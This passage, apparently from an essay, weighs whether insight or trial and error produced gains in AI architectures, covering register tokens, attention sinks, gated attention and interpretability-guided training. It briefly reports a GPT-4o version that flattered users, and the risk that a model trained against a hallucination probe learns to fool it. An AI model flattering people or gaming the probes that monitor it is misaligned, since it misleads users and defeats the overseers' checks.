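BASED, from 2024, continued this line of work by combining a form of attention that needs less computation with ordinary attention over a short window. No developer of a leading language model has reported using H3, Hyena or BASED layers. This work may have had an indirect influence, because Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead inventors, later co-invented Mamba, a state-space model that Nvidia uses alongside attention in some of its Nemotron models.

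### Register tokens

The register token is Potts's best example of inspection leading to a fix. A vision Transformer cuts a picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues noticed that Meta's DINOv2 model did surprisingly badly with LOST, a method that finds objects in pictures using a network's internal features, although the older DINO model had worked well with it.

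DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots in parts of the picture where there was nothing to see. The patches at those spots had internal values about ten times as large overall as those of other patches, and they made up about 2% of all patches. Only the three largest of six model sizes had them. In the largest model, they became distinct around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. Most of them looked like their neighbours, as patches of plain background do.

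Darcet and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, or *probes*, on the numbers for a single patch. The probes identified a patch's position in the picture 41.7% of the time for normal patches, but only 22.8% of the time for outliers. They identified the type of aircraft in a photograph with 79.1% accuracy from an outlier and 17.1% from a normal patch. The outliers had lost information about their own part of the picture and gained information about the whole.

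They proposed that large networks reuse uninformative patches as scratch space. This helps the network summarise the picture, but it hurts performance on any task that needs a good description of every patch. They therefore added a few extra tokens, called *registers*, which don't correspond to any part of the picture and which the network discards at the end.

The outliers disappeared. With a single register, a probe on that register identified aircraft 71.1% of the time, nearly as well as a probe on an outlier in a model without registers (73.3%). The table gives the scores without registers and then with four, for models trained in three different ways.

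| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Objects found by LOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 35.3 → 55.4 |
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 38.8 → 37.1 |

Adding four registers increases a model's computation by less than 2%. Darcet and colleagues didn't measure how these scores rise with training compute, so the gains can't be expressed as a multiple of training compute. On ImageNet, that multiple would be close to 1× for two of the three models. The large gain is in object discovery, but DINOv2 with registers still scored below the 61.9 that earlier researchers had reported for DINO.

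Extra tokens had been tried before Darcet and colleagues' diagnosis, including in vision models. Burtsev and colleagues added them to translation models in 2020 and improved the results. In 2022 Sandler and colleagues added them while adapting already trained vision models to new tasks, and found that the tokens didn't transfer well between tasks. The diagnosis gave a reason to add them from the start of training, since the network develops the habit during training. That makes a fairly good case that the inspection mattered.

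Meta's DINOv3, released in August 2025, includes four registers. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies the neurons that create the outliers and edits their activity in a finished model, without retraining it. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines which models have the problem. It counts the top 2% of each model's tokens as outliers, whereas Darcet and colleagues picked a cutoff by hand. Because this method labels some tokens as outliers in every model, the comparison depends on whether those tokens behave differently from the rest.

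### Attention sinks

Language models behave similarly. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted chatbots to handle endless conversations. A model that is writing text stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so the store keeps growing unless some are dropped. When Llama-2-13B kept only the last 1,024 tokens of a long book, its perplexity rose to 5,158, compared with 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens and the last 1,020.

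Above the bottom two layers, Llama-2-7B gave a large part of its attention to the first token, whatever that token was. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens *attention sinks*. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful to attend to. The first tokens are convenient because every later token can attend to them. To test whether their meaning mattered, the researchers replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, and perplexity was still only 5.60.

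This explains the collapse. If the first token holds 80% of a head's weight, removing it makes every other weight five times as large, and the head's output no longer resembles anything from training. Xiao and colleagues' method, StreamingLLM, always keeps the first four tokens. With it, models ran stably over 4 million tokens, and up to 22.2 times as fast as when they recomputed the recent window for every new token.

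StreamingLLM is clearly a diagnosed improvement, but it changes only how a finished model runs, so it doesn't save any training compute. It also doesn't let a model use more text at once. Xiao and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models with and without a dedicated sink token. The model with the sink token needed to keep only one initial token, but its perplexity was almost the same, at 18.01 compared with 18.05 for the ordinary model with four tokens kept. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, have a related feature, a learned sink for each attention head.

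Gated attention removes the sinks, but people found it in a different way. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, had noticed that an earlier design, which used gates to choose among several experts, kept much of its gain when there was only one expert left to choose. The gate itself seemed to help. They then compared more than 30 variants, with gates at five positions in the attention layer. The best one multiplies the output Y of attention by a gate computed from the layer's input X:

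Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

where W holds learned weights and σ is the sigmoid, so each gate lies between 0 and 1. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, this cut perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. Spending as many or more extra parameters on attention heads or experts reached only 5.95 to 5.98.

Qiu and colleagues looked for the reason only afterwards. The share of attention on the first token had fallen from 46.7% to 4.8%. A head with nothing to add could now close its gate and no longer needed a sink. When they restricted the gates to values between 0.5 and 1, so that none could close, the first token's share rose back to 45.1% and most of the improvement in perplexity disappeared. They also think the gate helps by adding a non-linear step between two operations that would otherwise be equivalent to one.

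Gated attention therefore counts as a product of trial and error that was explained well afterwards. Diagnosis had already led to the same remedy in 2023, however, when Bondarenko and colleagues gated attention in older Transformers to remove extreme values, which make it hard to store a model in fewer bits. Qiu and colleagues describe that work as the most closely related to theirs.

The paper's results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 400 billion tokens and again on 3.5 trillion, give an estimate of the gain. Without gates, the extra text lowered the loss by 0.193, or about 0.062 per doubling. The gates lowered it by 0.013 on the smaller amount of text and 0.008 on the larger, about the same as training on 1.15 and 1.1 times as much text. The same calculation gives about 1.2 times for a deeper model and 1.7 times for the mixture-of-experts model. All of these figures are approximate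 because the batch size differed between the two amounts of text, and the last one also assumes the 1.7-billion-parameter model's rate of improvement.

Gating also let deeper models train well at a high learning rate, where ungated ones failed to train properly. Qiu and colleagues also extended their models' context length from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 without further training. On a test of long texts, the gated model scored 58.8 at the full length and the ungated model 31.7. The researchers suggest that ungated models rely on their attention sinks in a way that the extension disrupts, but they offer no rigorous theory of this. Alibaba, where most of the team worked, uses gated attention in the attention layers of Qwen3-Next.

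### What counts as interpretability

None of these gains is very large, but neither are the gains from most single components. Every component that Gundlach and colleagues removed from the Transformer was worth less than 2×. leogao didn't say how large a contribution has to be to count as "major", but if it has to be much larger than that, almost nothing except the Transformer itself would qualify, however people found it.

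Potts's broader claim, that all major innovations derive from analysing how networks learn and behave, depends on his wide definition of interpretability. If free-form analysis of training counts, then so do residual networks, which started from a measured rise in training error, and pre-norm, which researchers adopted to make deep Transformers easier to train. If interpretability means studying the representations and circuits inside a trained network, those two no longer count, but H3, registers and attention sinks still do. Even the wide definition doesn't cover SwiGLU, which won a comparison whose author had no explanation for the result, or the web-text filter in *DataComp-LM*, which was chosen for its benchmark scores.

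Potts doesn't keep to the wide definition when he turns to safety. He discusses a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, found the causes by free-form analysis and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. He says that, as far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit or blamed particular weights, and that interpretability still has no success story in safety. By the standard he applies to capabilities, the GPT-4o case would count as one. If he used the same definition throughout, he would have either fewer successes in capabilities or more in safety.

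The sceptics' standard is hard to apply because nobody can rerun history without the inspection. The best available evidence is what researchers did before inspecting networks, or without doing so. For registers, that evidence is a failed attempt in the same field. For gated attention, researchers found the gate while searching for a better score, and afterwards explained it by the known problem of attention sinks. Rotary position encoding, another of Potts's examples, came from a derivation.

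### Using interpretability during training

All of these examples changed a network's design or how it runs. Some researchers have instead tried to control what a network learns during training. Gradient routing, from 2024, confines what a network learns from certain data to chosen parts of it, and concept ablation fine-tuning, from 2025, blocks unwanted concepts while a finished model trains on new data. Goodfire, a company founded to develop interpretability, describes a more ambitious plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, which drew on both methods. The company compares current practice to guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again.

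Goodfire's alternative starts from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features that people or programs can label. In its example, a model trains on mathematics problems with solutions written in pirate slang. The gradient would improve the model's mathematics and also make it talk like a pirate. By comparing the gradient with the labelled features, Goodfire can see both effects before the weights change. It aims to keep the first and discard the second, or to have a language model make that choice for every example using written principles.

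Deleting the pirate part of the gradient doesn't work, because training still produces the same slang in another way. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this, but its essay describes the pirate case as a toy problem that developers could solve by existing means, such as rewriting the solutions without the slang. The example shows that the company can separate the effects of a piece of training data, but not that doing so makes a better model.

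The closest thing to a result is Goodfire's work on hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence. The company trained a probe to detect them from a model's internal activity and used the probe to reward the model for avoiding them. A model trained this way might learn to fool the probe, so Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. It reports that hallucinations fell, that the method held up over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe still worked on the newly trained model. The company made these claims ahead of a paper it has promised. A drop in hallucinations also wouldn't count as algorithmic progress by most of the measures used so far, because it improves a model after its main training run without reducing the compute for that run.

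The larger promise, that controlled training will get much more out of each unit of compute, is still a plan. Goodfire says that its current methods handle mostly simple behaviours, that its ways of interpreting gradients are somewhat improvised, and that labels for parts of a network may go out of date as the network changes. It also acknowledges that developers who use interpretability tools to shape a model can't rely on the same tools as an independent safety check. As one possible solution, it suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another.

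## Calculating the share attributable to understanding

Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction gives the size of each gain up to 2023, and the history of each innovation suggests a label. Combining them gives a rough estimate of how much of the progress came from understanding. Suppose t is the fraction of the credit for the Transformer that belongs to understanding, c is the same fraction for the compute-optimal ratio of parameters to data, and r is the fraction for everything else. Understanding's share is then

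share = 0.72t + 0.16c + 0.12r

The weights are log shares of the 3,360× total. Each fraction runs from 0, for pure trial and error, to 1, for pure understanding.

| Change | Gain by 2023 | Log share | Label | Main doubt about the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% | Diagnosed | Nobody predicted that its advantage would grow with compute |
| Better division between parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% | Fitted | Whether a fit is understanding |
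| Mixture of experts | 2× | 8.5% | Uncertain | Its gain may also be much larger than 2× |
| Four later changes to the Transformer | 1.33× | 3.5% | Mostly derived or diagnosed | SwiGLU came from search |

With these labels, derived and diagnosed innovations supplied about 75% of the log gain, or 84% if mixture of experts is included. Nearly all of that share depends on labelling the Transformer as diagnosed. The next table shows the share under different labels for the two largest items. Its ranges allow for any labels on the remaining 12% of the gain.

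| Which large items count as understanding | Understanding's share |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0–12% |
| Only the division between parameters and data | 16–28% |
| Only the Transformer | 72–84% |
| Both | 88–100% |

Arguments about small components hardly affect the answer. If we divide the 3.5% in proportion to the gains in the ablations, SwiGLU gets about 0.4 points and rotary encoding about 1 point. Changing t by a tenth moves the total by 7 points, more than all four later changes together.

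There is a good case for giving the Transformer a t between 0 and 1, because its inventors' reasoning explains why they dropped recurrence but not why the advantage kept growing. One way to split the credit is to give understanding only the gain at the scale where the inventors worked. Gundlach and colleagues put the modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM at about 77× for 2017 levels of compute. Removing the 1.33× from later changes leaves 58×, which is half of the total gain on a log scale. Understanding's share would then start from 50% instead of 72%. At the much smaller scale of the ablations, the same calculation leaves 5.9×, or 22%. None of these choices is obviously right, since the inventors didn't predict a gain of 58× or 5.9× either.

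### What the calculation leaves out

The reconstructed total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000×, a gap of about 19% of their total on a log scale. If the 22,000× is correct, nobody knows how people found the improvements behind that 19%. The possible range for understanding then widens to 59–87% if only the Transformer, of the two large items, counts as understanding, and to 0–28% if neither does.

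Better data may explain part of the missing factor. Gundlach and colleagues left out their estimates for tokenisers and data because they were too uncertain, but together these would come to about 5× and cover most of the gap. The 2026 experiment with seven recipes and seven corpora found a larger gain from data, 12.0×. People found most of that data by testing filters, so adding the gain to the reconstruction as a product of trial and error would lower the Transformer's share from 72% to 55%. This adjustment is rough because the 12.0× covers a different period and is based on benchmark scores instead of loss.

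The choice of period affects understanding's share even more than the missing items do. In the same experiment, which started from a 2019 Transformer, data supplied about 72% of the gain. If the data work counts as search, understanding supplied at most 28%. The reconstruction gives a similar result when it starts from the early Transformer. The remaining gain is then only about 10×, and the division between parameters and data supplies 58% of it, which leaves at most 42% for derived and diagnosed changes.

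An earlier baseline would increase the share attributed to understanding. The LSTM is the current baseline, so it adds nothing to that share, although Hochreiter's calculation makes it one of the clearest examples of a derived innovation. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test the innovations that led to the LSTM. They note that many variations on it have little benefit, but the study they cite compared LSTMs with slightly different LSTMs, so it can't show how much compute the LSTM saved over the plain recurrent networks before it. Jozefowicz and colleagues compared the two in 2015 and found that the LSTM had a large lead, but nobody has converted that lead into a compute-equivalent gain on modern text.

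Residual connections are missing for a different reason. Both the modern and the Retro Transformer have them, and Gundlach and colleagues never removed them, so their contribution is part of the Transformer's 352×. The best clue to its size is the 2023 experiment in which Transformers without shortcuts or normalisation needed about five times as many training steps. A gain of 5× would be about 20% of the log total. Moving it out of the Transformer's row doesn't change understanding's share if both innovations were diagnosed, but raises the maximum share from 12% to 32% if the Transformer was mostly a lucky find.

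### Rules for a better classification

It is unclear whether anyone has published a list of innovations sorted by how much understanding went into finding them. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) sorts innovations by the company that produced them. The study took a list from a survey of language models, traced each innovation to the earliest paper that introduced it, and recorded which of the ten largest publicly documented models used it. Google's innovations were the most widely adopted, and OpenAI's were adopted about a third as often. This method would be a good start for a study of how innovations were found, but adoption doesn't measure the size of a gain, and a paper's date doesn't show when the reasoning took place.

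Anyone doing such a study would first have to decide what to count. Barnett listed 36 innovations in two open models. If each had equal weight, the Transformer would account for less than 3% of the total, but in the reconstruction it accounts for 72%. They could count the Transformer as one item or split it into parts. Its scaling factor, for example, came from a calculation, and its number of heads came from trials. Splitting it would give more accurate labels, but someone would have to measure each part's gain.

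The raters would also need dated evidence that the reasoning came before the test. Hochreiter's thesis provides this for the LSTM, and an argument for Muon was published days before its first record. A derivation that first appears in the paper announcing the result should count for much less. Full experiment logs would be better still. They exist for some of the AI agents in the speedrun, but people rarely keep or publish them.

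Raters need a separate rule for analogies, because counting every analogy as reasoning would give the same label to methods that came with an explanation and methods that didn't. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a blog essay by a machine-learning researcher, describes innovation as adding to a graph of methods. People can add an entirely new method, explain an existing one by connecting it to others, or notice a gap in a pattern and fill it. Highway networks, which borrowed the LSTM's gates, filled such a gap, and so did gated activations in the Transformer. Highway networks came with an argument about error signals, but the gated activations came with no explanation.

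Two people should rate each innovation independently, ideally without knowing how large its gain was. The study would have to report how many percentage points apart their final shares are, because the rate of agreement alone doesn't show this. Two raters could agree on nine innovations out of ten, disagree about the Transformer, and get final shares 72 points apart.

Raters could assign fractions to mixed cases. A rater who gives 0.5 to the Transformer, 0.25 to the division between parameters and data, and 0.5 to the remainder would get a share of 46%. The difference between 0.5 and 0.6 for the Transformer would be hard to defend, so a range for each item would better reflect the uncertainty.

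### Why papers are unreliable evidence

Papers usually present a motivation, then a method, then results, whatever order the work happened in. The essay on alchemy and rigour describes how a new idea fails, then half works, then suddenly works, and "very often it's unclear what specifically made it work". By then the researcher has tried many versions and reports the best one, which is like testing many hypotheses and publishing the one that passed. If each of 20 useless changes has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. An explanation written for that change will sound as reasonable as an explanation for a real improvement.

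Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe several habits that would mislead a rater, such as presenting speculation as explanation. Their main example is batch normalisation, whose inventors never defined how to measure the internal covariate shift they said it reduced. A later paper nonetheless called it "well-known" that this shift makes deep networks hard to train. By contrast, the paper that introduced dropout kept its speculation, a comparison with sexual reproduction, in a separate section on motivation.

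Another habit is crediting the wrong cause for an improvement. Lipton and Steinhardt cite work by Melis and colleagues, who re-tested a series of published improvements in language modelling. The original papers had credited new architectures, but the gains came from better hyperparameter tuning. When every design got the same tuning, a nearly standard LSTM did best. A rater who trusted the original papers could have labelled those gains diagnosed or derived, when they came from search.

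Mathematics can be equally misleading. Lipton recalls that early in his PhD, an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations because reviewers take them as a sign of depth. Steinhardt admits that he included a theorem of limited relevance in one of his own papers. Lipton and Steinhardt also cite the faulty convergence proof in the Adam paper, noting that it concerned a simpler kind of problem than the paper's main subject.

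These habits probably make understanding look more important than it was, because reviewers reward theory and novelty over tuning. Papers can also understate its role. Shazeer joked about divine benevolence, for example, although he had a reason to try gates. Lipton and Steinhardt don't say how common the habits are, and they only suspect that the problem is growing. They chose their examples from their own papers and from researchers they admire. Their essay therefore gives no basis for estimating how far to correct a tally based on papers.

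### Whether people would have found the same things anyway

Even a perfect classification of innovations by how people found them wouldn't show whether they needed to find them that way. Forethought argues that by now nobody could have overlooked the Transformer. An "awful implementation" of it in 2026 might be only 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but the advantage would still be obvious. If a method's advantage grows with compute, researchers need less judgement to recognise it as compute increases.

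Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1× a year. At that rate, according to the fitted curves, the early Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows about 1.6× a year, so a version with only a tenth of the full gain would need about five years of compute growth to reach the same advantage. On this view, good reasoning and careful engineering made the Transformer's advantage visible years earlier but added nothing to the total gain that laboratories would eventually have reached. If people would have found that advantage before 2023 anyway, understanding contributed close to nothing to the 2023 total, even though 72% of the gain has a diagnosed origin.

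Forethought's argument assumes that a crude Transformer will train. A researcher who tried the 2017 design without learning-rate warmup could easily have concluded that attention doesn't work without a recurrent network. People also have to think of a design before they can test it, however much compute they have.

Some historical evidence suggests that if one group had not made a discovery, another would have. Highway networks and residual networks appeared within months of each other, and separate groups arrived at Swish and at gated attention by different routes. But these were all fairly small steps from existing designs, and no second group independently invented the Transformer.

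Gundlach and colleagues are more pessimistic about search. If a method helps small models only slightly, researchers may reject it before testing it on large ones. They also raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse and large ones better. Limited compute would then make it harder to discover improvements as well as to benefit from them.

This applies much better to Chinchilla scaling than to the Transformer. According to the fitted curves, the early Transformer was already about 6× as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP. Researchers would have found this advantage in a search using very little compute, provided they had included the Transformer among the candidates and tuned it well. Chinchilla's better division between parameters and data saved almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and small experiments had led Kaplan and colleagues to the opposite advice.

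If Forethought is right, understanding mainly saves time, and a laboratory can replace much of it with compute. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a laboratory without enough compute to test ideas at scale needs some other way to tell which ones will work at that scale. A theory that predicted scaling exponents would do this, and researchers would gain more from it than from other kinds of understanding, but Simon and colleagues list it among the field's open problems.

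### What researchers say about it

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said that "machine learning has become alchemy" while accepting an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (Synced, 2017). He argued that researchers didn't know why some algorithms worked and others didn't. François Chollet, also at Google, agreed that people in the field relied on "folklore and magic spells" (MindBlog, *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?*, 2018).

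Yann LeCun of Facebook called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought that demanding theory first was dangerous. He said researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because there was no guarantee that they would train properly, despite ample evidence that they did. He objected to choosing methods because they were easier to analyze, while ignoring others that worked better.

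Recent evidence supported LeCun. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues had shown that standard image networks could memorise randomly assigned labels. The usual theory of generalisation was based on how many patterns a type of model could fit, so it couldn't explain why the same networks did well on new images when trained on real labels. Someone guided by that theory would have expected large networks to fail. But LeCun's list of inventions is selective. Radio came before information theory, but it followed from Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which had predicted radio waves.

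Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said that the problem wasn't a lack of theory and that "math for math's sake won't help". He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would teach newcomers what experienced people knew by intuition. He also agreed that alchemical methods speed the field up. The following year, according to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, he and several colleagues proposed that researchers run ablations on new algorithms, the method Gundlach and colleagues later used to measure where the gains came from.

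Neither of them put a number on the share. The exchange shows that a leading critic and a leading defender both thought practice was well ahead of theory. It is much weaker evidence about diagnosis, because an engineer can find a fault by measuring a network without any theory of why networks learn. LeCun named "understanding (theoretical or otherwise)" as a goal. A theorist who joined the debate in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (Windows on Theory, 2018) compared the situation to cryptography before Shannon and before Diffie and Hellman, when people had many working tricks and little theory.

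Eight years after the speech, Simon and colleagues still described the training of large models as "more alchemy than science". Their 2026 paper proposes a theory called *learning mechanics*. It would predict averages, such as the loss or how sharply it curves, without following every weight, much as a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. They hope it will greatly reduce the need for hyperparameter tuning and help developers design datasets. Both tasks now depend mostly on trial and error.

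Simon and colleagues argue that theory is already useful, citing scaling laws, rules for transferring hyperparameters, theoretically motivated optimisers such as Muon, and a method for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. Of these, only the scaling laws appear in the reconstruction of progress up to 2023. Simon and colleagues also say that it remains "fundamentally unclear" why some optimisers work better than others. They attribute much of the past decade's rapid progress to the field organising itself around shared benchmarks, which is a form of efficient search.

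Their testimony deserves some weight because theorists have an interest in saying that theory matters, and these theorists say it has mattered little so far. But they are also arguing for a new research programme, which is easier to justify if the field has run mostly on guesswork. Daniel Kunin, who led the paper with Simon, told Imbue that practitioners had followed a kind of gradient descent, seeing what works and moving in that direction.

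Researchers who say this are probably describing how they spend their days. A typical week includes many failed runs and adjusted settings, and hardly anyone has worked on an invention as large as the Transformer. Denain and Wu's finding that final training runs take only a minority of research compute is consistent with this. But the calculation of log shares weights each innovation by its gain, so one well-reasoned design can outweigh years of tuning. Most of the work could therefore be trial and error while most of the gain comes from a few ideas that people had reasons to try.
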